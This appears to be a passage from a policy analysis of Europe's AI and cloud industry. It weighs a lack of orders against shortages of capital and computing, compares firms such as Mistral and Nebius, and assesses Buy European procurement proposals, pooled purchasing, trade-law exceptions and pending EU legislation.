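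Mistral's models still trailed the American ones that year, so better quality cannot explain the jump. Nervous European buyers cannot explain all of it either. If 60% of $400 million came from Europe, $160 million came from elsewhere. Mistral's total revenue a year earlier was $20 million, so its sales outside Europe grew at least eightfold. Companies in Asia and America have no reason to buy from a French company for Europe's sake. Some may want independence from American suppliers for their own reasons, and many were simply buying AI during a general surge in demand.

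### Five companies compared

If a company can sell over the internet to the whole world, it is not obvious why it should need customers at home. Nobody in Stockholm has to buy a program before somebody in São Paulo can. Five of Europe's best-known AI companies show when home matters and when it doesn't. They publish different things about themselves, so their sizes are only roughly comparable:

| Company | What it sells | Size | Main customers | What became of it |
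|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable, Stockholm | A tool that builds apps from a description | Over $200 million annualised revenue (late 2025) | Individuals and companies worldwide, online | Grew very fast, using other companies' models |
| DeepL, Cologne | Translation | Over 100,000 business customers (2024) | Businesses worldwide, with Germany, Japan and the US among its big markets | Independent, worth about $2 billion in 2024 |
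| Mistral, Paris | Models, software and computing power | Over $400 million annualised revenue (February 2026) | Large companies and governments, about 60% of revenue from Europe | Building its own data centres |
| Helsing, Munich | Military AI and drones | Worth about €12 billion (2025) | European governments and Ukraine | Grew with defence budgets |
| Aleph Alpha, Heidelberg | Language models, later tools for using them | Over $500 million announced in 2023 | German public bodies and industry | Stopped competing on large models in 2024 |

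Lovable and DeepL weaken the general claim that European AI companies lack customers. Lovable reported $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after its launch, without help from a purchasing rule or from banks that favour European suppliers. Anyone with a credit card could try it in five minutes. DeepL won its users with translations that many of them thought were better than Google's.

The industry initiative's partial answer is that Lovable isn't the kind of company it means. When the Commission's new fund for growing companies made Lovable one of its first investments, EuroStack dismissed the choice as public relations, because a consumer app does nothing for Europe's infrastructure. Lovable also relies on large models from American laboratories, so part of each subscription goes to the United States. This position is reasonable, but it narrows the premise to companies that sell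 infrastructure or sell to large organisations, which leaves out much of what investors call European AI.

For those companies, home customers do matter. A hospital group or a car factory buying an AI system wants engineers on site, a contract under its own law, and a chance to talk to a similar organisation that has used the system for a year. Caffarra and colleagues point out that a failure there can stop a production line or endanger a patient, so many industrial companies keep their machines on their own premises and move cautiously. The first few reference customers usually have to be nearby. Defence companies depend almost entirely on the home market, since a company like Helsing can hardly build a business on sales to China and would face American rivals for Pentagon contracts.

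Aleph Alpha had the kind of backing the argument prescribes, but it still gave up competing on large models. Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group invested in it, and the state administration of Baden-Württemberg was an early user. A defender of the argument can reply that its public customers bought trials rather than large deployments, which is the problem that needs correcting. A critic can reply that Aleph Alpha had its country's best-connected customers and still fell behind, so it lacked something else, most likely computing power or a good enough model. Both replies fit what is publicly known, and knowing how much the customers paid would help to decide between them.

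### From orders to better products

The March 2025 letter claims that industry will build once it can expect sales. The Escape Forward essay *European digital sovereignty is an industrial project* makes the same claim: "we will build it for you if you underwrite the investment with a contract". It follows that quality would improve too, because suppliers who know what a customer needs can spend the money on that.

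For example, suppose a data centre costs €100 million to build, wears out after five years, costs €10 million a year to run, and earns €40 million a year when full. Over five years it costs €150 million and can earn at most €200 million, so, leaving interest aside, its owner has to keep it 75% full to break even. A cautious bank will not lend if the owner can only hope to reach 75%. If customers sign five-year contracts for 60% of the capacity, they commit €120 million, and the owner can earn the other €30 million by selling a little over a third of the remaining capacity. The bank will then probably lend, even though the building and the market are the same.

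American hyperscalers need no such contracts, Caffarra points out, because they can fill spare machines with their own services and existing customers. Mistral has openly adopted the method for the one gigawatt of computing capacity it plans by 2030, with customers committing to units of it for five years. EuroStack calls this an established way to finance infrastructure, as in energy. Mistral has not disclosed the customers or the terms. The contracts also shift a risk to customers, because AI chips improve quickly. By the fourth year, a rival with newer machines may charge much less while the committed customers still pay the old price.

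For the promise to work, orders have to bind the buyer for years, which expressions of interest do not. Orders also have to be large relative to the supplier's fixed costs, and the initiative's own writings differ on how large. Caffarra and colleagues write that moving even a small share of purchases could make a major difference to European suppliers. Caffarra and Sohns reject reserving only the most sensitive work for them, arguing that the advantages of size run through the whole stack, so suppliers confined to a niche would stay expensive and immature. A small share could be enough for an email company, whose costs are modest. It would do very little for a company training large models, because training costs the same however many customers use the model, and a better one may replace it within months.

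Quality also depends on the customer. A ministry that cannot tell a good system from a poor one, or has to accept whatever European offer it gets, pays for growth but learns nothing about quality. Lygonis wants suppliers to earn support through real use rather than trials. This is sensible because a system that hundreds of clerks use every day draws complaints that a trial does not.

### Rival explanations

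Almost all the obstacles cited in this debate are real, but only some are binding, meaning that they limit a firm's sales now. Suppose an AI company could sign €60 million worth of orders a year, has enough chips to serve €40 million worth, and has enough staff to install €80 million worth. It will earn €40 million. Doubling its orders would change nothing, while more chips would raise its sales to €60 million, where orders would become the limit. The shortage of orders helps keep the company small in the long run, but the shortage of chips is the binding cause today.

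The argument about labour law concerns large companies more than start-ups. If a company starts ten risky projects with 100 people each and nine fail after a year, the wages come to 1,000 years' pay. Dismissing the staff of the nine failures adds 225 years' pay if each dismissal costs three months' pay, and 1,350 if it costs 18 months' pay. In the second case, the one success must earn almost twice as much to justify the attempt. Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem, who have made this argument in the European debate, think it explains why big European companies stick to safe improvements. It would help to account for the middle-technology trap. Denmark, where dismissal is easier than in most of Europe, leads the EU in using AI, but one country is weak evidence. Dismissal costs also hardly explain what happened to Aleph Alpha or Mistral, whose few hundred employees were in high demand elsewhere.

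Guinea and colleagues, who write for the free-trade think tank ECIPE, find that companies use digital tools less widely in countries that restrict trade in digital services more tightly. Finland and Denmark have the highest use and some of the lightest restrictions, and Greece and Latvia are at the other end. Richer countries tend to have both better technology and lighter rules, so the pattern may owe as much to wealth as to regulation. The rules that AI companies complain about most, the data protection regulation and the AI Act, also apply throughout the EU, so they cannot explain why member countries differ.

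American suppliers must also obey those laws in Europe, but they are a greater burden for small suppliers because much of the cost is fixed. A compliance bill of €2 million is 1% of revenue for a company that earns €200 million and 20% for one that earns €10 million. More orders would reduce this handicap without any change in the law.

**Fragmented markets.** In the January 2025 pitch, this was the leading cause, and it is one of the reasons demand is missing. A company that sells an AI system to hospitals in Bavaria may need new contracts, new approvals and a new language to sell to hospitals in Spain, so it has to enter a market of 450 million people piece by piece. Caffarra and colleagues find that buyers are divided too, and do not notice how much influence their combined purchasing would have. If each government buys European by choosing its own national supplier, more orders could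 even make the national markets harder to unite.

For companies that train models, a shortage of computing capacity is the strongest rival explanation to a lack of customers. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the developers' site Developpez, attributes Mistral's loss of ground to a lack of computing power and funding, even as its sales grew. Caffarra insists that Europe has plenty of money for data centres and would build them if customers appeared. Mistral's plans suggest that the two shortages are hard to separate. At its planned site in Sweden, the same chips are to serve customers during the day and train new models at night, so customers would help pay for research, but only after somebody has bought the chips. The site will have 23 megawatts of capacity, and Mistral's plan for 2030 is more than forty times that.

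The Commission wants to triple the EU's computing capacity by 2035 and is backing very large AI "gigafactories". Its proposed law does not limit who may build the data centres, so critics such as the European Pirate Party expect American companies to gain most. EuroStack objects that the gigafactories subsidise suppliers without securing users. That would be a serious fault if a lack of orders is what holds European AI firms back, but a minor one if European developers are already waiting for computing capacity.

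European AI clouds could settle much of this by publishing how much of their capacity is in use, since idle machines would suggest a lack of orders and a waiting list would suggest a lack of machines. Until they do, the argument has to be judged by what each kind of company sells. A lack of orders probably does hold back suppliers with a finished product and large, cautious buyers, such as a company selling document search to ministries or computing power to factories. For a laboratory trying to match the leading American models, it is at most part of the problem. Mistral had more than a hundred large customers by early 2026, but the model it released that autumn still trailed models from four Chinese developers that publish their weights.

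## The funding gap and how it depends on sales

A company like Mistral has to buy chips and hire engineers before its customers pay it anything, so it can have plenty of orders and still run out of money. Investors cover those early costs, and they have much less to spend in Europe than in the United States.

The funding gap is the shortage of capital for European firms that are past the start-up stage and trying to grow. The amount a firm needs depends on its age and what it makes.

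### From prototype to data centre

Young technology companies rarely get bank loans. They sell shares to venture capital funds, which manage money from pension funds, insurers and other investors, usually for about ten years. The funds expect to lose money on many companies and earn it back on a few, when those companies list on a stock exchange or sell to a larger company.

AI companies raise much larger sums as they grow. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the average early-stage investment in an AI company at $11.8 million and the average later-stage investment at $131 million. A few very large deals raise these averages, and the median across all stages was $5 million.

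| Stage | What the money pays for | Who usually provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A prototype and a test of whether anyone wants it | Wealthy individuals, small venture funds |
| Early growth | A finished product, a larger team, the first customers | Venture funds |
| Later growth | New countries, more products, preparing to list | Large venture funds, big companies |
| AI computing | Chips and data centres | Banks, bond investors, shareholders, customers who pay in advance |

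AI computing costs far more than the other stages. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, expected to invest $12–14 billion in 2025 and well over twice that in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Its Dutch-based rival Nebius expected to invest about $27 billion in 2026, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). No European venture fund and few American ones could pay for that.

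### How large the gap is

The published figures measure different things. *Europe's venture capital gap and the financing of high-growth firms* (Baumann, Gati and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank article, compares the total size of venture funds by fund location. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, compares only later-stage investments. The OECD counts venture investment in AI companies by company location.

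| Measure | EU | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of all venture funds (Baumann and colleagues) | €150 billion | €930 billion | 6 |
| Later-stage venture investment (Jacques Delors Centre) | $21.3 billion | $133 billion | 6 |
| Venture investment in AI companies, 2025 (OECD) | $15.8 billion | $194 billion | 12 |

A few very large deals inflate the AI ratio. The five largest in the world came to nearly $63 billion, four times what all the EU's AI companies received. If all five went to American companies, the ratio without them would be about 8. The American economy is also about 50% larger than the EU's, which explains a little more of the difference but far from all of it.

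European companies raise less money each, and there are also fewer of them. *Clearing the funding hurdles*, from the European Investment Bank (EIB), reports that European companies with venture funding had raised 50% less by their tenth year than their peers in Silicon Valley. EIB (2024) puts total European venture investment at about a sixth of the American total. If each company gets half as much and the total is a sixth, Europe must be funding about a third as many companies. This rough estimate probably understates how many companies are missing, because Silicon Valley is the richest part of the American market. Larger investments in companies Europe already funds would therefore close only part of the gap.

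S&P Global (2026) reports that European investors put more money into local AI companies than into American ones. It also reports that private equity and venture firms in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83% more than the year before. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal roughly doubled to $17 million. Caffarra's point that Europeans invest their savings in the United States may still be right, because most savings never reach a venture fund, and households and insurers can buy American shares directly.

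Venture capital is also a small part of what Europe invests in AI. An experimental OECD estimate puts AI-related investment in the EU, including what established companies and public bodies spend internally, at up to €294 billion in 2023. That is about 2.4 times the venture investment in AI companies worldwide that year. Europe's shortage of money is therefore much greater for new, independent companies than for AI in general.

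### Why Europe has less growth capital

Pension funds are part of the explanation. They can wait ten years for a return because they will not pay many of their members for decades. Baumann and colleagues find that American venture funds get more of their money from pension funds and foundations, partly because of differences in pension systems and rules. Many European countries pay today's pensions from today's contributions, so they have no comparable pool to invest. Governments partly make up for this. According to EIB (2025), the EIB's group provides 24% of the venture capital market and 30% of the venture debt market (loans to young companies).

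European companies rely more on banks, and bank loans are poorly suited to risky companies. Suppose a bank lends €1 million to each of ten start-ups for a year at 7%. If three fail, it gets back about €7.5 million of its €10 million, however well the other seven do. A venture fund that invests €1 million in each of the same ten also loses its money in the three that fail, but if one of the others grows twentyfold in value, that stake alone is worth €20 million.

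Investors put relatively little of the available money into companies in other EU countries, where company law and tax rules differ. The Commission's idea of a "28th regime", an optional set of company rules valid across the EU, is meant to make such investments simpler.

Investors also need a way to sell their shares. If few companies list at home, a venture fund cannot easily return its investors' money, and those investors are less willing to back the next fund. Baumann and colleagues report that European companies are often sold to foreign buyers or listed on foreign stock exchanges. American investors can speed this up by encouraging a company to move its headquarters. They also bring money, contacts and experience that European companies often can't find at home.

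The Bertelsmann report's two examples of foreign takeovers, Arm and DeepMind, are odd illustrations of the funding gap. Arm was a profitable company on the London stock exchange when SoftBank bought it in 2016 for about £24 billion. It did not lack growth capital, and a public fund would have needed nearly three times the €10 billion with which Bria and colleagues would start theirs to keep it. DeepMind fits better, since it needed years of expensive research when Google bought it in 2014. But it had almost nothing to sell, so a rule steering orders to European suppliers would not have helped it, and only investors willing to wait could have kept it independent.

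### Whether money or orders come first

The industry initiative believes that companies can raise money once they have orders, since banks will lend against a signed long-term contract. A company with such a contract can borrow instead of selling shares, which leaves its founders in control.

Evidence from the European Central Bank suggests that this is not always enough. Baumann and colleagues compared companies that had at least one venture deal fall through between 2010 and 2026. The median European company had nearly twice as many employees as the median American one and was growing about 15 percentage points faster, although the two were similar in age and patents. If the companies with failed deals were already growing quickly, a lack of demand is unlikely to have been their main problem. The comparison covers all industries, though, and Europe has more manufacturers. An investor looking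 for the next Google might reasonably prefer a small software company to a larger, faster-growing maker of car parts.

Funding also affects sales, because buyers worry about suppliers that may not survive. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a small supplier with little cash and a large one for a five-year contract. The small supplier has an 8% chance of going bankrupt in any year, the large one has a 2% chance, and replacing a failed supplier would cost the hospital €3 million.

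| Supplier | Chance of failing within five years | Expected cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, little cash | 1 − 0.92⁵ = 34% | €1.02 million |
| Large, well funded | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10% | €0.29 million |

The small company has to charge about €0.7 million less to make up for the risk, even if its product is just as good. An investment that cut its risk of failure to 2% would make that discount unnecessary. Capital would therefore bring this company orders, while a Buy European rule would make the hospital accept the risk without reducing it.

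Orders and capital depend on each other, so either a large order or a large investment could lead to the other. Which works better depends on whether a lender can use the order as security.

### Nebius: European company, American orders

Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out AI computing power, is a good test of the initiative's view because it has published details of its contracts and borrowing. It separated from the Russian internet company Yandex in 2024. The sale of Yandex's Russian business left it with engineers, a data centre in Finland and more than $2 billion in cash, so it did not begin as a typical underfunded European start-up.

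Its growth since then has come largely from two American customers.

| Contract | Headline value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $17.4 billion, up to $19.4 billion | Five years of computing from a data centre in New Jersey |
| Meta, November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years of computing |
| Meta, March 2026 | Up to $27 billion | $12 billion of dedicated computing, plus up to $15 billion of unsold capacity |

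The headline values of the three contracts add up to about $47 billion, but $15 billion of that is closer to a guarantee than an order. Nebius (2026) intends to sell that capacity to other customers, and Meta has promised to buy whatever is left, which could be nothing. Without the guarantee, the contracts total about $32 billion.

Nebius's contract with Microsoft alone averages about $3.5 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the maximum yearly value of the sovereign cloud contracts that the European Commission awarded in April 2026. Nebius's revenue rose from $146 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $981 million a year later, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026).

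In July 2026 Nebius borrowed about $775 million until 2030. It secured the loan with AI chips already in use and payments due from an "investment-grade" customer, one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default (Nebius, 2026). *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the interest rate at roughly 6.8%, or about $53 million in the first year. Lenders offered significantly more than Nebius wanted, and ABN AMRO, ING, Deutsche Bank and Crédit Agricole all took part. European banks will evidently lend to a European AI company when they trust its customer to pay.

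The loan, however, came after the machines were running and the customer was paying. It let Nebius recover money it had spent and use it to build more, but someone else had to pay for the machines first. In the third quarter of 2025 Nebius spent $955.5 million on equipment and property, more than six times its revenue, as TechInformed reports. On its earnings call for that quarter, Nebius (2025) told investors that it had sold all its capacity and could grow only as fast as it added more. It had limited the first Meta contract to the capacity it had available, according to a letter from its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, quoted by Capital Brief. A company raising money has reason to stress demand for its product, but Nebius's rapid growth since then makes its account credible. Nebius had enough orders at that point but lacked machines and the money to buy them.

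Since then, Nebius's customers have provided more of the money. EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026) reports that about 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026 included advance payments, which covered 50–60% of the investment needed to serve them. For contracts signed in the third quarter, the payments covered more than 100%, according to Eastmoney's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100%* (2026). Nebius plans to invest $40–45 billion in 2027 and expects advance payments and loans secured on its most creditworthy customers to cover 75–85% of it. That would still leave $6–11 billion to fund, or between two-fifths and two-thirds of all the venture capital EU AI companies received in 2025.

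Shareholders therefore still matter. One of them, Nvidia, invested $2 billion in Nebius five days before the second Meta deal, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026). Nebius buys Nvidia's chips, so some of that money will probably return to Nvidia as sales.

Nebius's experience strongly supports the claim that long-term orders from creditworthy customers attract capital. It does not show that the orders have to come from Europe, since Microsoft and Meta placed them without any interest in European sovereignty. Europeans may benefit from these American orders, because Nebius plans to use its July loan to build capacity for AI start-ups and other companies. But the company depends heavily on two customers that also build their own data centres and could do more of the work themselves when the contracts end.

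Few European technology companies could borrow this way. A lender can take back chips and rent them to someone else if the borrower fails, but it can't do that with a software company's engineers. The loan also depends on the customer's credit rating, so a start-up's five-year order is worth much less to a bank than Meta's. Most European governments are very safe debtors, so a ministry could give a cloud company something nearly as good as a Microsoft contract by committing to five years of payments.

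### What public money can replace

The largest EU programme under discussion is the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in 2025 as part of the EU budget for 2028–2034. Meyers (2025), in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?*, puts its digital share at about €55 billion and warns that governments may reduce it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind the paper, but the fund's relative size is easy to check. Over seven years, €55 billion is about €8 billion a year for all digital spending, and Nebius alone plans to invest about five times that annual amount in 2027. The fund would pay out nothing before 2028.

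Other programmes aim at the growth stage. Under the European Tech Champions Initiative, the EIB and national governments invest in large private venture funds, which choose the companies. The website HumanXAI (2026) reports that the initiative's first phase invested €2.5 billion and that the funds backed 35 EU companies. In December 2025 the EIB and its venture arm, the European Investment Fund, committed €1.25 billion to a second phase. The EIB has also planned an "exit platform" to help finance acquisitions and stock market listings, according to ITPro's *European bank aims to keep startups local*. The platform would address a cause of the gap that more venture money alone cannot fix.

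The Jacques Delors Centre wants an EU fund for growing companies with heavy investment needs, partly because very few European venture funds manage more than €1 billion. A fund of €200 million cannot sensibly put €100 million into one company, because a single failure would cost it half its money. The centre sees the EU fund as a temporary measure until slower reforms, such as those to capital markets, take effect. The Sovereign Infrastructure Fund that the industry initiative requested in March 2025 is still a proposal.

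Public money is most useful where sales cannot pay for the work. It can support research that has no customers yet, as was once true of DeepMind's, and the maintenance of widely used open-source code that few users pay for. Supporters of an EU fund for such maintenance have asked for at least €350 million from the next budget, which is little compared with the cost of AI computing. Purchasing rules would not achieve the same thing, because there is often no company to buy from.

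Grants and public investments are a poor substitute for customers, who test a product by using it every day. Governments also cannot match private lending for data centres, but they could make lenders more willing to lend, as Meta did for Nebius.

The data centre in the earlier example would earn €200 million over five years if full and has to be 75% full to break even. If its owner has customers for only 45% of its capacity, a government could promise to buy whatever remains unsold, up to 30% of capacity, which would be enough for a bank to lend. If the owner later finds customers for another 20%, the government pays for only 10%, or €20 million, and gets computing time in return. If the owner finds no more customers, the government pays €60 million for capacity that it may not need. Paying less than the market price can encourage the owner to keep looking, but the government would then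 have to guarantee more of the capacity.

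## Buy European rules and pooled purchasing

A government usually has to hold a tender before it can guarantee a data centre's unsold capacity or give a European cloud company a five-year contract. EU law requires it to treat bidders equally, so it normally cannot choose a company for being European. Private companies can choose any supplier, but nobody can make them choose a European one. The industry initiative therefore proposes a binding rule for public buyers and voluntary alliances for private ones.

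### Reversing the default

EuroStack calls the EU's current approach "buy from wherever". A ministry that prefers a European provider to an American one has to justify the preference case by case, and the rejected bidder can sue. EuroStack would reverse this for cloud, AI and other strategic digital technology. Ministries would "procure sovereign" by default, and a ministry that wanted an American service would have to show that no viable European one existed.

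EuroStack models its Buy European proposal on the Buy American Act, which requires US federal agencies to prefer American goods. The Act is a weaker precedent than EuroStack suggests, because its preference covers goods rather than services such as cloud computing, and because the US government waives it on larger contracts for many trading partners, including the EU.

Suppose a hospital group needs a cloud service for its appointments. Under EuroStack's plan, each bidder would first submit company registers for its whole corporate group, a declaration of its ultimate owners and a signed statement that no foreign government can control it. If three bidders passed, they would compete as usual, and if none did, the hospitals could buy from an American company. The difficult case is a single European bidder that charges 40% more than its American rivals or lacks a function the doctors use every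 day. EuroStack sets no price limit for such cases, so how much business the rule moved to European firms would depend on how officials interpreted "viable".

The EuroStack proposal calls for an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Under a directive, each country would usually have two years to write its own version, and American suppliers could concentrate on the countries with the weakest rules. Guidelines would achieve even less, because an official who follows them against binding law risks losing in court. The European Commission has also chosen regulations for its own proposals, so this part of the plan is no longer in dispute.

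### The security exception

The main legal obstacle is the World Trade Organization (WTO) Government Procurement Agreement, whose members have opened many of their public contracts to one another's companies. Members include the United States, Japan, Canada and Britain, but not China. The agreement also forbids treating a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. EuroStack's ownership test would do that to the Irish subsidiary of an American group, so the plan needs an exception.

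EuroStack relies on Article III of the agreement, which lets a government take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms, or when the purchase is "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". EuroStack argues that the state's digital infrastructure fits this description because a foreign government could read the data or stop the service. It adds that Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives member states a similar right.

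The words "it considers" leave governments a lot of room, and few people would object if an intelligence agency refused a foreign cloud. The security argument gets weaker as the rule covers more of the stack. Caffarra and colleagues write that almost every layer can become relevant to security, since sensitive information passes through email, login systems and data analysis. But if every email system is indispensable for national security, the agreement hardly protects anyone who sells software, and other governments could use the same reasoning to shut out SAP.

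EuroStack's stated motives could also count against it. It says digital sovereignty is "not an economic preference", but also says the exception will make a "muscular, pro-European industrial strategy" compatible with trade law. Its test rewards bidders for doing their research in Europe, which does not protect anyone against spying or a shutdown. WTO panels do examine such claims, and in 2022, under a similar clause in another agreement, they rejected the American argument that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security measure. The United States appealed to a court that no longer had any judges, so the rulings never took effect. The EU could do the same if it lost, but it has criticised that conduct for years.

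Article 346 is narrower than EuroStack's account of it. One part lets governments keep secret any information whose disclosure would harm their security. Another allows protective measures, but only those connected with arms, munitions and war material, a condition that EuroStack leaves out. The EU's Court of Justice also reads such exceptions strictly. Austria cited security when it hired a single company to print its passports without a tender. The court ruled against it in 2018 because a tender with strict confidentiality rules could have protected the information. Judges could likewise find that encryption is enough to protect a town's stored records. Encryption cannot prevent a shutdown, so the risk of one is a better argument for an ownership rule.

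Each member state also decides for itself whether to use the treaty exception. EuroStack accepts this for weapons and says that Poland should remain free to buy American missiles. But its regulation would forbid the Polish government from buying American cloud services even if it considered them safe. EuroStack answers that it needs the exception only to deal with objections from trading partners. The EU would then need some other legal basis for imposing the rule on its own members.

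The European Commission takes a more cautious route in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. It relies on the EU's powers over the single market and industrial competitiveness, and reserves the stricter requirements for activities that help preserve "public order". The wording probably reflects a separate exception in the WTO agreement for measures necessary to protect public order. Under this exception, a government cannot decide for itself whether a measure is necessary, and it may not discriminate arbitrarily, so its measures have to match the risk. The Commission's approach is therefore easier to defend, but it covers far fewer purchases.

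### Buyers' alliances

Caffarra and colleagues propose that private companies with similar needs pool part of their technology purchasing, probably within one industry and one country at first. Banks, insurers and pension funds are leading candidates. Since January 2025, the EU's digital resilience regulation, DORA, has required them to manage the risks of depending on outside technology suppliers, so their directors already have to think about the problem. Caffarra and colleagues suggest that Dutch, German and Nordic institutions start with work that is not central to their business, such as storing the archives they must keep for regulators.

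For twelve banks, it might go like this:

1. Each bank says that it would join if enough others did. This commits it to nothing.
2. An intermediary asks the banks what they need and combines the answers into one list. The list might include free export of data, standard interfaces, help with moving, and a supplier that foreign disclosure laws cannot reach.
3. The intermediary examines the suppliers, so the banks do not all have to repeat the work.
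4. It publishes one request for offers on behalf of all twelve.
5. The banks commit to a volume, for example €2 million a year each for five years.
6. A shared team helps them move, and they split its cost.

The commitments in the fifth step total €120 million, the amount that would probably have secured a loan for the data centre in the earlier example. Before the fifth step, the alliance gives suppliers information but no income. Caffarra and colleagues present the lack of obligation as an attraction and compare joining to buying a cheap option. They add that the intermediary bears the loss if the scheme fails, but this is true only until the banks sign. After that, a bank that has moved its archives to a supplier that goes bankrupt bears the loss itself.

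An alliance could also succeed without ordering anything from a European supplier. Caffarra and colleagues mention that members could use their combined demand to bargain with the hyperscalers. If Amazon responded with a 20% discount, each bank might reasonably take it and stay. The alliance could prevent this by making American companies ineligible, or by asking for a deposit that members would lose if they withdrew.

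The EuroStack foundation offers to be the intermediary and says it is neutral, with "no commercial interest in play". Its first board came from six companies that sell technology, and one of the paper's four authors works for one of them, the cloud platform Upsun. The foundation would accept a smaller role and wants to step back after three to five years. It could still be an organiser, but the banks should choose the people who evaluate the suppliers.

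For newer technology, the paper suggests that manufacturers and energy companies could jointly rent European computing power to develop AI, for example to predict when machines will break down, while each keeps its operating data on its own premises. It also suggests that start-ups could receive computing credits from European providers in place of the hyperscalers' free credits.

Some of the ideas would need public money. In one, an intermediary buys computing on long contracts and resells it on short ones. It might pay €2.00 an hour for a chip over five years and find that customers will pay only €1.60 this year. In a sizeable market, a government would probably have to cover the 40-cent loss, which again raises the budget question that the industry initiative hoped to avoid by concentrating on demand.

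### The recovery package

Caffarra and colleagues suggest starting with an emergency package that companies could activate if their American supplier cut them off. Members would choose the hardware, storage, network, computing, management tools and applications in advance, and test how they work together. Once employees were used to the replacement, some companies might also move ordinary work to it.

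The shared backup package is probably the easiest part of the plan to sell, because a company can join without giving up a system that works. But it is harder to supply than an ordinary backup. For example, 20 companies might each need 100 servers in an emergency. A fire might affect one or two of them at a time, so 200 shared servers would be enough, while a shutdown ordered by Washington would affect all 20 on the same day and require 2,000.

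Someone has to pay for those machines until they are needed. The supplier could rent them out for work that can stop at short notice, such as training AI models, and charge the members only for priority. The members also have to keep up-to-date copies of their data with the new supplier, since they may be unable to retrieve the data after the cutoff. A package with reserved machines and current data would give European suppliers a steady income. A list of suitable products would cost almost nothing but would be of almost no help in an emergency.

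### Competition law

Competitors who buy together can break competition law, for example by forcing suppliers' prices down too far or learning too much about one another's business. Caffarra and colleagues see "no conceivable antitrust risk". They argue that no group of banks or energy companies buys enough cloud services to dictate prices, and that an intermediary can keep members' information separate. They also report that Martijn Snoep, head of the Dutch competition authority, confirmed this view at an event in April 2025.

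The argument about suppliers' prices is sound, but the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also cover the market in which the members sell. Under the guidelines, joint purchasing poses little risk to competition if the members' combined share is at most 15% in both the purchasing and selling markets. The largest Dutch banks together hold far more than 15% of Dutch banking. Exceeding the threshold does not make an alliance illegal, but the banks would have to show that buying storage together does not weaken competition for mortgages or savings. They probably could, since storage is a small part of their costs.

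An American supplier excluded by the alliance's requirements might also complain of a boycott. Members would be legally safer if each remained free to buy elsewhere, but their commitments would then be less useful to the chosen supplier's bank. Snoep's remark is encouraging, but it does not bind the Commission or the German authority.

### What the EU has proposed

The Commission made three legislative proposals in 2026 that favour European suppliers or restrict foreign ones. None was law at the beginning of December.

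| Proposal | Date | Effect on digital purchases | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Accelerator Act | 4 March | No preference for cloud or software | Dispute over what counts as European |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | 3 June | Minimum sovereignty levels for public buyers' cloud services | Before Parliament and the Council |
| Public Procurement Act | 9 September | Buyers may give points for being European | Before Parliament and the Council |

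The Industrial Accelerator Act is the closest of the three to an ordinary Buy European law. It is meant to raise manufacturing from 14.3% of the EU's GDP in 2024 to 20% by 2035 (Verellen, *How European Is 'European'?*), and it would attach "Made in EU" conditions to public purchases and subsidies in industries such as steel, cement, aluminium and cars. The required European share starts at 5% for concrete and 25% for aluminium (Stanciuc, 2026, *Made in EU rules cover concrete and cars, not software*), and the Act does not cover cloud hosting or engineering software.

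The European Commission says it left data centres out because the Act's measures for speeding up permits were designed for factories. That does not explain why the purchasing rules omit cloud services. One likely reason is that a rule about where a product is made works better for aluminium than for cloud computing. Amazon's Frankfurt data centre would pass such a test, although EuroStack's concern is its American ownership.

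EuroStack had asked for a law limited to digital technology because it feared that a broader one would be held up by disagreements. That fear has proved correct so far with the Industrial Accelerator Act. The Commission wants to count content from countries that have a free trade agreement with the EU as European, and Verellen reported on 17 November that the EU's institutions still disagreed about this definition.

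Cloud services got their own proposal in June, as part of a technology sovereignty package that also included a revision of the Chips Act. The Cloud and AI Development Act would require each government to assess which of its activities matter to public order and which of the upper three sovereignty levels each one needs. Other public bodies would need only level 1. If an assessment showed that an activity needed a different provider, the government would have up to twelve months to move it.

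EuroStack would get some of what it wanted from this Act, though usually in a weaker form:

| EuroStack's request | What the Act would do |
|---|---|
| One binding definition for the whole EU | Yes. A service that one country recognises at a given level would count in all of them |
| Exclusion of foreign-controlled suppliers from strategic digital purchases | Only at levels 3 and 4, and level 3 would admit suppliers from approved countries |
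| Exceptions only where no viable European offer exists | Exceptions for lack of a suitable service, for a recent tender without suitable bids, and for disproportionate cost |
| Extra credit for contributing to the European economy | Yes, for innovative cloud services and AI systems, but the criteria may not be decisive |
| Mainly open-source software | Governments would have to encourage it |

The biggest difference is that EuroStack would exclude American providers unless a buyer could justify an exception, whereas the Act would admit them unless a risk assessment supported excluding them. Meyers cites the Commission's estimate that the Act would close between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts to non-EU companies. The range is wide because much depends on how governments assess their own risks. Meyers adds that European cloud companies would need significant work to reach the highest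 level, which bars foreign control over the development of any software component. A government could then cite disproportionate cost and buy elsewhere.

Meyers also expects the United States to be among the countries approved for level 3. After the Anthropic shutdown, the Commission would have to interpret its own criteria loosely to approve the United States, but it might come under pressure to do so in trade talks.

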